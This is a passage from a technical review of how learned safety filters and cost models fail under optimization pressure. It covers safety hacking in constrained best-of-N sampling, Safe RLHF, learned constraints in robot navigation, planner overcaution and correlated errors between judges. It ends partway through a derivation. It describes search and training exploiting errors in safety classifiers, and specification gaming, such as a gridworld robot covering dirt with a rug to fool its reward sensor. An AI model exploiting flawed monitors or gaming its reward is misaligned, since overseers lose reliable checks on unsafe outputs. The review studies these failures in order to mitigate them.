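Language models allow a direct test of a learned safety signal, because researchers can draw hundreds of answers to the same prompt and see which one a search would pick. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto did this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026). They added a filter to best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The filter is a safety model that first discards the answers it rates too risky. If it rejects every answer, the procedure returns nothing.

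This is a simple cost budget. The measured cost is the safety model's estimate of the chance that an answer is unsafe, and the budget is a ceiling on that estimate for each answer, not on the average. N sets how hard the procedure searches for reward.

### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as the search returning an answer that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion (a false acceptance). The term doesn't imply intent, since the language model writes its answers without reference to the filter.

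Safety hacking has two stages. In the first, contamination, the filter mistakenly accepts unsafe answers into the feasible set. In the second, amplification, the reward model picks those answers more often than random selection would. If 2% of the accepted answers are unsafe, random selection gives a 2% chance of safety hacking, and anything above that is amplification.

A filter that accepts some bad answers limits the results of a search even when nothing ranks the answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The standard tests miss some bugs, so they checked the accepted programs with more thorough tests. For any one task, more attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

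Across many tasks, allowing more attempts can worsen the overall results, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a buggy program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows mathematically that, on difficult prompts, the chance of a false acceptance rises as a model draws more candidates.

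### How much search it takes

Whether amplification follows depends on the highest rewards among the safe and unsafe answers that pass. For any reward score t, let a be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let u be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking is at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

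The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is safe, accepted and above t. The second subtracts the chance that no accepted answer, safe or unsafe, is above t. The difference is the chance that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe accepted answer does. If no safe accepted answer ever scores above t, but 1% of all answers are unsafe, accepted and above t, the bound is about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

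There is a matching upper bound, which can be reassuring:

1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − u − a)^N.

Suppose that 1% of answers are safe, accepted and above some score, and 0.01% are unsafe, accepted and above it. At N = 500, the chance of safety hacking is then at most 5.5%. If the ratio of safe to unsafe accepted answers stays at 100 to 1 above every higher score, the chance settles near 1% as N grows.

The limit theorem covers the case where the ratio shifts towards unsafe answers. Suppose a score threshold t can rise with N so that, among accepted answers scoring above t, the expected number of safe ones goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. The chance of safety hacking then approaches 100%. If this happens on some share of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking is at least that share in the limit.

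The condition is met, for example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed but more widely spread on unsafe accepted answers than on safe ones. Any difference in spread is enough as the number of answers grows without bound, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are unsafe, with the same true rewards as the safe ones but errors that are 10% more widely spread. The selected answer is then as likely to be unsafe as safe only when the search covers around a trillion answers.

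Safety hacking can occur even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe answer appears with probability ε, barely passes the filter and gets a slightly higher reward score. The search returns it whenever it appears among the N sampled answers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at one in 10,000, the average errors of the filter and the reward model are tiny, yet the chance of safety hacking is 63% after 10,000 answers and 95% after 30,000. Safety hacking becomes likely once N reaches about 1/ε, however small ε is. The case is extreme because the reward model always prefers the unsafe answer.

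### A simulation with 1% false acceptances

Wachi and colleagues first tried the procedure on three artificial classes of answer. The filter accepted any answer with a safety score of at least 0.8, and the learned reward was the true reward plus normally distributed error.

| Class of answer | Share | Safety score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
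| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe and rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. At the largest N, the accepted answers in a typical draw include about 3,200 safe ones and 82 unsafe ones. The highest learned reward is usually about 1.5 among the safe answers and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones, because the learned reward's errors are five times as large for unsafe answers. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the rate of safety hacking near its starting level for every N.

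Further runs isolated the cause of the safety hacking. When the researchers gave both accepted classes the same error of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32, because the safe answers have a higher true reward. When the unsafe class had an error of 0.6, the rate of safety hacking was about 70% at N = 8,192. Without the unsafe accepted class, the rate was zero at every N. The simulation confirms the mechanism the theorems predict, but the researchers chose the fivefold difference in error, so the simulation can't show how common such differences are.

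### Two reward models under the same filter

The experiment with a real language model used 714 test prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which accepted an answer if it rated the answer at least 95% likely to be safe. The researchers used a different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to decide which accepted answers were really unsafe. That classifier judges whether an answer carries out a given harmful behaviour.

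With the first reward model, Beaver, safety hacking rose from 9.1% to 13.4% as N rose from 1 to 256. The chosen answers' reward scores increased, but their quality fell according to GPT-5 mini, a separate language model that penalised both unsafe and useless answers. When the researchers replaced Beaver with a second reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels, safety hacking fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

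The search returns an unsafe answer if no accepted answer is safe or if the best unsafe answer outscores the best safe one. The table gives the rate of each at N = 256 and includes a run with a different filter, ShieldGemma. All rates exclude cases in which the filter rejected every answer.

| Reward model and filter | Safety hacking at N = 1 | Safety hacking at N = 256 | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscores safe |
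|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, Llama Guard | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork, Llama Guard | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Beaver, ShieldGemma | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

At N = 1 there is only one answer, so an unsafe answer cannot outscore a safe one, and all the safety hacking is of the "no safe answer" kind. Sampling more answers nearly eliminates that kind, because at least one is usually safe, but it also gives unsafe answers more chances to outscore safe ones. The added risk was larger than the reduction with Beaver and smaller with Skywork.

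The result with ShieldGemma is in the same direction as the main result for Beaver but weaker. The rate rose by less than three percentage points, and the two rates being compared have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. At N = 256, the accepted answers included both safe and unsafe ones in about 39% of cases, and the search chose an unsafe answer in 35% of those cases.

### Why the reward models differed

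Among the accepted answers, unsafe ones were overrepresented in Beaver's highest scores, while safe ones were overrepresented in Skywork's. This is probably because developers trained the two models differently.

Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a method for training language models under a safety constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method trains a reward model on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgements of harm. On a harmful request, the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness will therefore tend to favour unsafe answers that pass the filter.

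Skywork acted partly as a second safety check. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 26 million pairs of answers selected to reflect a wide range of preferences, including safety. The version in the experiment scored 82.8% on a test of choosing harmless answers, compared with 56.8% for a model of the same size from the previous generation.

If this explanation is right, the standard practice of putting helpfulness in the reward and safety in the constraint has a drawback. It simplifies the optimization problem, but the reward does nothing to steer the search away from harmful outputs that the constraint wrongly accepts. A reward that also penalises harm can make the constraint's errors less damaging. This protection depends on the reward model's accuracy, though, and the search puts the reward model under full optimization pressure. Skywork's good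 result up to N = 256 may therefore not hold at larger N.

The reversal gives each side of the debate some support. The Beaver result supports the view that Goodhart's law applies to constraints too. Every answer the search returned was within the safety budget, but the share of unsafe answers grew with optimization pressure, even though the filter had not become less accurate.

The Skywork result supports the view that a measure is under less pressure as a constraint than as a target. The same filter, with the same mistakes, became safer with more search. As in the normal model, the effect of more search depends on whether the reward favours harm. Even the increase with Beaver was modest, at 4.3 percentage points for 256 times as many answers.

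### Staying close to the accepted answers

If amplification comes from concentrating on a few high-scoring answers, a limit on concentration should contain it. Let π₀ be the distribution that results from picking at random among accepted answers, and let κ be the share of them that is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues measure how far another way of choosing, π, departs from this with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

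χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

Like the order-2 Rényi divergence that Zhang and colleagues propose, which equals ln(1 + χ²), it is zero if π and π₀ are identical and grows as they move apart. The theorem states that the chance of returning an unsafe answer differs from κ by at most

√( χ² κ(1 − κ) ).

With κ = 2.5%, as in the simulation, a divergence of 1 allows a rate of at most 18%, and safety hacking can be certain only at a divergence of 39 or more. Picking the highest-scoring of n accepted answers gives a divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. For 256 accepted answers this is about 127, so the bound allows any rate up to 100%. If a designer fixes the divergence in advance, the bound holds for every N.

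Wachi and colleagues turned this into a method called constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. It keeps the filter but replaces the choice of the top answer with a weighted lottery. The method first clips reward scores to a fixed range, so that no score can be extreme. It then maximises the average clipped reward minus (β/2)χ², where β sets the price of concentration. The solution gives each accepted answer a weight of

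max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is its clipped reward and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers below the cut-off have no chance, and above it the chance rises in a straight line with the reward. The divergence can never exceed the width of the reward range divided by β.

The idea comes from work on reward models without a safety filter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that picking the top-scoring answer can eventually make results worse as the number of answers sampled (N) grows, whereas a similarly weighted lottery doesn't. On a set of maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell when they picked the top answer, but didn't fall with the lottery.

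In the simulation, cPes with β = 1 kept the safety hacking rate between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N, while the theorem guarantees only that it stays below about 34% with these settings. With a smaller β, cPes behaved more like picking the top answer, and the rate at N = 8,192 rose to 4.2% for β = 0.1 and 15.2% for β = 0.02.

On the real answers, cPes reduced amplification with Beaver and kept the safety hacking rate closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork it did worse than taking the top answer. At N = 256, the safety hacking rate was 8.7% with cPes and 6.8% with the top answer. Skywork's top answers were safer than average, and cPes spread its choices over more of the other answers. The theorem limits departures from κ in both directions, so it also limits how far a good reward model can bring the rate below κ. cPes also can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has let in.

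An operator therefore has to know which kind of reward model they have before choosing between the two methods. Based on the theorems, they could check by counting how many safe and unsafe accepted answers score above a high reward threshold as N grows, but someone would have to determine which of those answers are truly unsafe.

### Ranking by cost as well as reward

Another option is to include the measured cost in the ranking. Chittepu and colleagues score each answer as r − λc, where c is the learned cost and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and return the highest-scoring one. They choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the average cost just meets the budget. Unlike a filter, this score rewards every reduction in measured cost, so it puts direct optimization pressure on the cost model.

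According to learned cost models, calibrating λ to 0.6 worked as intended. A smaller λ exceeded the budget, and a larger one reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. But when GPT-4o mini rated the harmlessness of answers to 1,024 prompts, its ratings hardly differed between λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so it seemed to be rating overall quality in both cases. That explanation is plausible, but the result would look the same if the search had partly selected for errors that the cost models share.

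*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe answers from a similar search with N = 10 that penalises measured cost, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. It also warns that very large N may no longer give the best answer when the reward and cost models contain errors.

### A classifier as the judge

The measurements of safety hacking have a similar weakness, because they use the HarmBench classifier as a proxy for true safety. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 answers. *JailbreakBench* (2024), whose prompts were among those in the experiment, found 78.3% agreement on 300. These error rates, 11.7% and 21.7%, are much larger than the changes of 4.3 and 2.3 percentage points used to judge whether safety hacking rose or fell.

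Agreement with human labels may be lower on answers counted as safety hacking. Llama Guard must accept such an answer and the HarmBench classifier must flag it, so the two classifiers disagree on every one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four classifiers, including these two, with more than 6,600 human labels on answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, their accuracy was close to chance. The sample was deliberately hard, so this result doesn't conflict with the higher figures on ordinary mixtures.

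In the same comparison, the classifiers tended to misjudge the same answers. When three of them were all wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. If Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier both miss the same harmful answer, the experiment counts it as safe, which makes the measured rate too low. False alarms from the HarmBench classifier make the rate too high.

The contrast between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than the percentages themselves, since both runs used identical labels. Random labelling errors would tend to shrink the difference between the two. A systematic error could still skew the comparison, for example if Beaver favored long, detailed answers and the HarmBench classifier tended to flag those by mistake.

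The results also have limited scope because every prompt is a harmful request, which makes false acceptances common and ties helpfulness closely to harm. On ordinary questions, most answers would be safe before any filtering, and a helpfulness reward would be much less likely to favour the unsafe ones. The rates therefore describe how the procedure performs under misuse and can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in everyday use.

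The search was also mild. It drew at most 256 independent answers from a fixed model, which could not learn what gets past the filter. An agent that plans in steps or revises its answers can use earlier scores to choose what to try next. Wachi and colleagues think this could amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but their theorems and experiments cover only independent answers.

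## Evidence from reinforcement learning under a learned cost

A policy in training, by contrast, can learn unsafe behaviour that the cost signal misses. Each update moves it towards a better combination of reward and measured cost, so errors in the cost can shape its behaviour.

True harm can exceed the budget after such training for several reasons, only one of which is gaming. In gaming, the policy shifts towards behaviour whose harm the cost signal misses, so the cost error becomes more negative as training continues. In plain estimation error, the signal is too low on ordinary behaviour as well, so a policy that uses its full measured budget causes more harm than allowed. In unstable training, the measured cost itself exceeds the budget because the Lagrange multiplier adjusts too late or too strongly, which can happen even with a perfect signal.

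### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, the method behind the Beaver reward model, also trains a language model directly against a learned cost. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often complied with harmful requests. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

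Besides the harmlessness rankings, the cost model learned from the safety labels, which give its scale a meaningful zero. For each labelled answer y, its training loss includes the term

−log σ( s(y) C(y) ),

where C(y) is the predicted cost, s(y) is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term is small if harmful answers get positive costs and harmless answers get negative ones.

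The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. With a limit on the average, very low costs on some answers can offset the high cost of a harmful one, and the stricter limit makes this harder.

During training, the multiplier λ follows the rule

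ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ (average measured cost − budget),

where α is a learning rate. Because the rule changes the multiplier's logarithm, λ never quite reaches zero, so the cost stays under slight pressure even when the model has budget to spare. Dai, Pan and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4, the extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did less well than the adjusted multiplier.

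Over three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model. The crowdworkers judged the answers without the cost model, so its errors can't by themselves explain the fall. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes an earlier run of the method and reports the drop in cost as measured by a static cost model. This result shows only that measured cost fell, which would also happen if the policy had learned to hide harm.

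The human check was not completely independent of the cost model, because the project's crowdworkers did the check and also supplied the model's training labels. Both would therefore miss any kind of harm that these workers tend to overlook. The workers also often disagreed about safety, with an agreement rate of 66.5%.

The researchers trained new cost models in each round, using answers from the latest version of the language model. From the second round, they added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. The language model therefore never trained for long against a cost model that lacked data on its recent behaviour. The result is good evidence that a learned constraint with repeated relabelling can reduce harm, but it does not show how much the language model would have gamed a fixed cost model.

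The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones was 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Accuracy may have dropped because obvious cases became rarer as the language model improved, but the new prompts also changed the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint.

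### Comparing learned and true costs

Simulated robots allow a more direct test, because the simulator counts every collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses three navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In Goal, a robot drives to a target around obstacles. In Push, it moves a box to the target, and in Button, it must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. The true cost is the number of collisions in a 1,000-step episode.

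The methods that learned a cost did not have access to this number. They learned from the answers to 20,000 queries about which of two runs was safer and whether each run was within the true budget. A program answered the queries using the true costs, so the labels contained no human error.

Like Safe RLHF, PPO-BT learns its cost with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. RLSF, an earlier method, learns to classify each step as safe or unsafe and counts the unsafe ones. PbCRL is the researchers' own method. PPO-Lag trains on the true cost, so it shows what the training algorithm can do with a perfect signal. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with budgets in brackets.

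| Task | Method | Reward | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | PPO-Lag | 23.5 | None | 20.7 (20) |
| Goal | PPO-BT | 24.3 | 0.1 (0) | 27.0 (20) |
| Goal | PbCRL | 23.4 | 0.5 (0) | 18.5 (20) |
| Goal | RLSF | 5.8 | 89.5 (20) | 8.2 (20) |
| Push | PPO-Lag | 4.8 | None | 36.2 (35) |
| Push | PPO-BT | 4.1 | 1.6 (0) | 41.9 (35) |
| Push | PbCRL | 3.2 | −0.7 (0) | 34.9 (35) |
| Push | RLSF | 1.1 | 80.5 (35) | 20.1 (35) |
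| Button | PPO-Lag | 9.0 | None | 38.3 (40) |
| Button | PPO-BT | 9.0 | −0.5 (0) | 50.8 (40) |
| Button | PbCRL | 8.7 | −0.1 (0) | 37.5 (40) |
| Button | RLSF | −2.0 | 78.0 (40) | 4.3 (40) |

With PPO-BT, the learned cost ended close to its budget in every task, while the true cost exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%. Imperfect training explains little of this excess, because PPO-Lag, which used the true cost, exceeded its budget by at most 1.2 collisions, compared with 7 to 11 for PPO-BT. In Push and Button, though, PPO-BT's results varied between seeds by almost as much as the excess.

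RLSF's learned cost, by contrast, was far too high, so the robot gave up most of its reward to avoid dangers that mostly did not exist. PbCRL stayed within the true budget in all three tasks and earned nearly as much reward as PPO-Lag in two of them.

Li and colleagues trace PPO-BT's failure to the shape of the cost distribution. One collision often leads to several more, so a few runs have very high costs. The Bradley–Terry model learns the order of the runs but tends to spread their scores symmetrically, which shrinks the extreme scores and lowers their average.

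Suppose the delivery robot makes ten batches of a hundred trips, with a budget that allows an average of two near misses per batch. Six batches have no near misses, three have 3 each, and one has 20. The true average is 2.9, which is over budget. A learned cost with a budget of zero might score the six safe batches −1, the next three +1 and the worst +2. These scores would rank the batches correctly and separate those over the limit from those under it, but their average would be −0.1, which is within budget.

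For the same reason, a cost model's accuracy at classifying runs is a poor predictor of how safe the trained policy will be. In Button, PPO-BT's cost model classified 82% of runs correctly and PbCRL's classified 80%, but only PbCRL's policy stayed within the true budget.

The evidence points to estimation error rather than gaming. When the researchers had the cost models score the same 5,000 runs of Goal, the true average cost was over the limit, but PPO-BT's estimate was under it. When the constraint is active, this underestimate causes harm because the reward pushes the policy up to the learned limit, wherever that limit is.

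PbCRL corrects the shape of the learned cost by requiring unsafe runs to score above a positive threshold, not merely above zero. It also reserves 2,000 of its queries for runs from the policy being trained. Without these later labels, true cost rose to 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push, both over budget.

That comparison comes closest to a test for gaming, since the policy trained against a cost model fitted only to another agent's runs. But that model might have been wrong about any policy that behaved differently from that agent. In Push, the excess was also smaller than the spread between seeds.

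A preliminary test with a small language model gives another reason to check the learned cost against a second measure. Safe RLHF and PbCRL reached almost the same learned cost (−2.97 and −3.03), but their harmlessness win rates were 76.5% and 82.1% when a separate language model judged the answers.

### Errors in predicting the total

Training can go wrong even when each step's cost is recorded correctly, because it also depends on estimating how much cost an action will lead to later. Many algorithms train a network, called a critic, to predict this total. Off-policy algorithms save data by reusing experience from earlier versions of the policy, but this makes the critic less reliable for the current version.

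Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the predictions tend to be too low. Let Q(a) be the true total cost of action a and ε(a) the critic's error, which averages zero. When the multiplier is positive, training favours actions with a low predicted cost, and

E[ min ( Q(a) + ε(a) ) ] ≤ min Q(a),

where each minimum is over the available actions. This is the optimizer's curse applied to a cost. The critic then uses its own low predictions as targets when it learns about earlier steps, so the bias accumulates. If each step added the same bias b, the total would approach b/(1 − γ), or ten times b with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

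Wu and colleagues measured the bias by running the current policy for 100 episodes at a time and comparing the actual costs with the critic's predictions. SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, severely underestimated its costs and often violated the constraint.

Their analysis also limits the argument that a constraint tolerates imprecise measurement better than a target does. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, but the multiplier depends on comparing the estimated cost with a fixed budget. If the true cost is just over budget and the estimate just under, as can easily happen when the constraint is active, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

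Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, has one correction for estimation error and another for instability. For estimation error, it trains several critics from different starting points and replaces the predicted cost with

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions,

so the policy has to treat disagreement between the critics as extra cost. For instability, it adds a penalty on the squared distance from the budget. This acts like a multiplier that rises at once when the policy goes over the limit and falls quickly when the policy is back within it.

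The researchers tested each correction by removing it. Without the allowance for disagreement (k = 0), violations rose significantly, and in two tasks the policy never settled within the budget. Without the squared penalty, training oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and constraint satisfaction. Either problem can therefore cause violations on its own. With both corrections, CAL satisfied the constraints about as well as the best on-policy methods, which learn only from data collected by the current policy, and needed much less data.

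The gain in constraint satisfaction was smaller on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the policy bid on each advertiser's behalf and had to meet that advertiser's target return on investment. In the last of four weeks, CAL missed the constraint 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still describes underestimated costs as a frequent cause of violations in this kind of training.

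Of these studies, this one shows most directly how pressure on a cost can produce error, because the bias in the formula arises only when training tries to lower the cost. The bias resembles regressional Goodhart, but it isn't lasting gaming of the cost signal, since every collision still enters the data and new experience can correct the critic. By contrast, if a delivery robot's sensor misses people at its side, the robot never records those events, and more experience wouldn't help.

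### Errors in predicting where actions lead

Some agents learn a model of how the world responds to their actions and plan inside it. They can underestimate cost because they are wrong about where an action will take them. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on this error:

true cost per step − predicted cost per step ≤ γβ × average model error,

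where β is a scale factor for total future cost and the average is over the situations in which the model expects the policy to find itself. If a designer adds a penalty at least this large to the predicted cost, any policy that appears to be within budget really is.

For a world with finitely many states, the researchers give a penalty that works with any chosen probability and shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action. With 100 states, four actions, costs between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, an action that the agent has tried 100 times in a state still has a penalty of about 10 per step. This is ten times the highest possible cost, so there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

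Their practical method, CAP, therefore scales the penalty by a factor κ and adjusts it after each episode:

κ_new = κ + α (true cost − budget).

The penalty grows when the agent breaks the real limit and shrinks when the agent stays below it. CAP had no violations during training in small grid worlds. In larger control tasks, including some where the agent saw only images, it had fewer unsafe episodes than methods that learn no model of the world.

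CAP deals with estimation error, and its adjustment relies on the true cost from the environment. If a robot's near-miss sensor were faulty, its operator would need another way to count near misses to use the adjustment. Using the sensor's own count would relax the penalty just when the sensor was missing the most.

### Errors that make a planner stop

Cost errors can also make an agent too cautious. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a planning experiment where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving a square area. The planner sampled many possible paths, kept those that best met the constraints, and sampled again near them, without training a policy.

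The constraint signal was the distance to the edge of the forbidden disk or the square, with negative values for violations. The researchers made the signal or the planner's model of motion worse in several ways and ran each version with five random seeds.

| Version | Closest distance to goal | Smallest true margin, disk | Smallest true margin, square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact margins | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
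| Learned margins | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Margins learned from half the area | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact margins plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact margins, wrong model of motion | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

The noisy margins and the margins learned from half the area never led the robot into danger, but they made it stall far from the goal. The model trained on half the area had to extrapolate to the rest, and it treated safe places there as dangerous.

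The noise probably made the planner cautious because it scores a path by its worst step. If eight steps have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the lowest of the eight errors averages 1.42 standard deviations below zero. Most paths therefore look more dangerous than they are. Choosing among many paths has the opposite effect, because it favours paths whose errors make them look safer, but that effect was weaker here.

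With the wrong model of motion, the robot reached the goal but violated constraints in three of the five runs. The planner had exact margins for the positions it predicted, but its model got the robot's speed wrong by 80%, so the robot's actual positions were different. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. This experiment doesn't separate that effect from ordinary prediction error, and five runs in one simple setting can't show how often either occurs.

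Roldan Sanchez and colleagues replaced the exact simulator with learned predictions in a harder task, where a robot pushed a block past an obstacle. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in a lane, violations of the obstacle constraint rose from 0.5% to 10.4% of the time. When staying in the lane had priority, time outside it fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. The planner's settings also differed between the two versions, so the learned predictions may not fully explain these changes.

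Stalling kept the first robot safe only because it could stop instantly. In another test, the researchers gave the robot momentum and placed the forbidden disk 1.6 units ahead. The robot avoided the disk at a speed of 1.4, when it needed 0.82 units to stop, but at a speed of 2 it needed 1.67 units and entered the disk, even though its constraint signal was exact.

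## Which features of a cost signal change the outcome

The cost signals in these experiments failed for different reasons, and a repair for one failure often doesn't help with another. For instance, a sensor with a blind spot needs a different repair from a sensor with random noise.

### What the cost measures

A cost that measures something the reward doesn't can catch behaviour that the reward overlooks. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example, in which a robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which hold dirt and one a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so a cell with covered dirt counts as clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

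The cost adds one unit whenever the robot covers dirt, and one more if the robot is still carrying dirt when the 40-step episode ends. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's count has therefore reached the bin or added one unit of cost. In any episode,

rise in sensor reward = true reward + cost.

This holds exactly, so the cost measures the whole gap between the sensor's reward and the true reward. A hard cap of K on the cost would guarantee that the true reward is never more than K below the rise in the sensor's reward. Osei instead subtracted a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost, which amounts to a fixed Lagrange multiplier.

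Without the penalty, the trained robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. With the penalty, it covered none and delivered two of the four. Osei writes that the robot also stopped abandoning dirt, but the reported totals include one unit of cost even though the robot covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode with an undelivered piece. Discounting could explain this, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than the one unit the robot earns immediately by picking up dirt.

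The experiment favours the cost in several ways. Osei wrote the cost to target two known exploits, and it directly registers covering, which the reward sensor can't detect. A robot that found a third exploit, such as pushing dirt to where the sensor doesn't reach, would not be penalised for it. Demonstrations of honest cleaning also filled half of each training batch, because random exploration rarely finds the full sequence of steps to the bin. The penalty was not enough without them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. Osei also trained both robots on a single layout, so the result may not carry over to others.

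The example still shows why a different measurement can help more than a better one, just as the delivery robot would gain more from a crude side sensor than from a more accurate front sensor.

### Errors that the cost shares with the reward

Cost errors do more damage when the reward favours options whose true cost is underestimated. In the extreme case, where the reward was the cost error with its sign reversed, a large search made the budget useless. Learned reward and cost models could come closer to this case if they learn from the same data or start from the same base model, because both may then miss the same harm.

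Suppose each model misses 10% of harmful answers. If the misses are independent, 1% of harmful answers get past both models. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.01 + 0.09ρ,

which reaches 10% when the two models always miss the same answers.

Correlations between models' errors can be large. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured them for language models that judge which of two answers is better. The average error correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Between the strongest commercial models and the open ones, it was only 0.07. With these correlations, 2.9%, 6.0% and 1.6% of harmful answers in the example, respectively, would get past both models. These percentages only illustrate the scale, since picking the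 better of two answers is a different task from detecting harm.

The causes of correlated errors are less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a higher correlation within model families on one dataset but not on another. Two judges that differed only in random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

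*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* comes closest to testing this feature directly. Replacing the Beaver reward model with Skywork roughly halved safety hacking at N = 256, even though Skywork and the filter, Llama Guard 3, both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1. Skywork's training on safety preferences probably mattered more than the shared base model.

A cost signal can still be unsafe when its errors are unrelated to the reward, though. In case B of the normal model, the reward equaled the harm and was independent of the cost error, yet the search still selected options with very negative errors. To rule out both problems, a designer has to check whether high-reward options are more harmful than others and whether the cost signal underestimates their harm more. Both checks require some options whose true harm is known.

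### A margin below the budget

Designers can set the training budget below the level of harm they would accept. Safe RLHF did this by lowering its limit from 0 to −3. The margin absorbs moderate underestimates of harm, but a fixed margin protects less as the agent searches more options, an effect the normal model quantifies.

Take case B again, with a sensor error of standard deviation σ, and lower the budget from 0 to −m. An option with harm x now just meets the budget if its error is −(x + m). Leaving out constants, the density of that combination is

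exp( −x²/2 − (x + m)²/(2σ²) ).

As before, the harm that a search through n options reaches follows from setting this equal to 1/n and solving for x:

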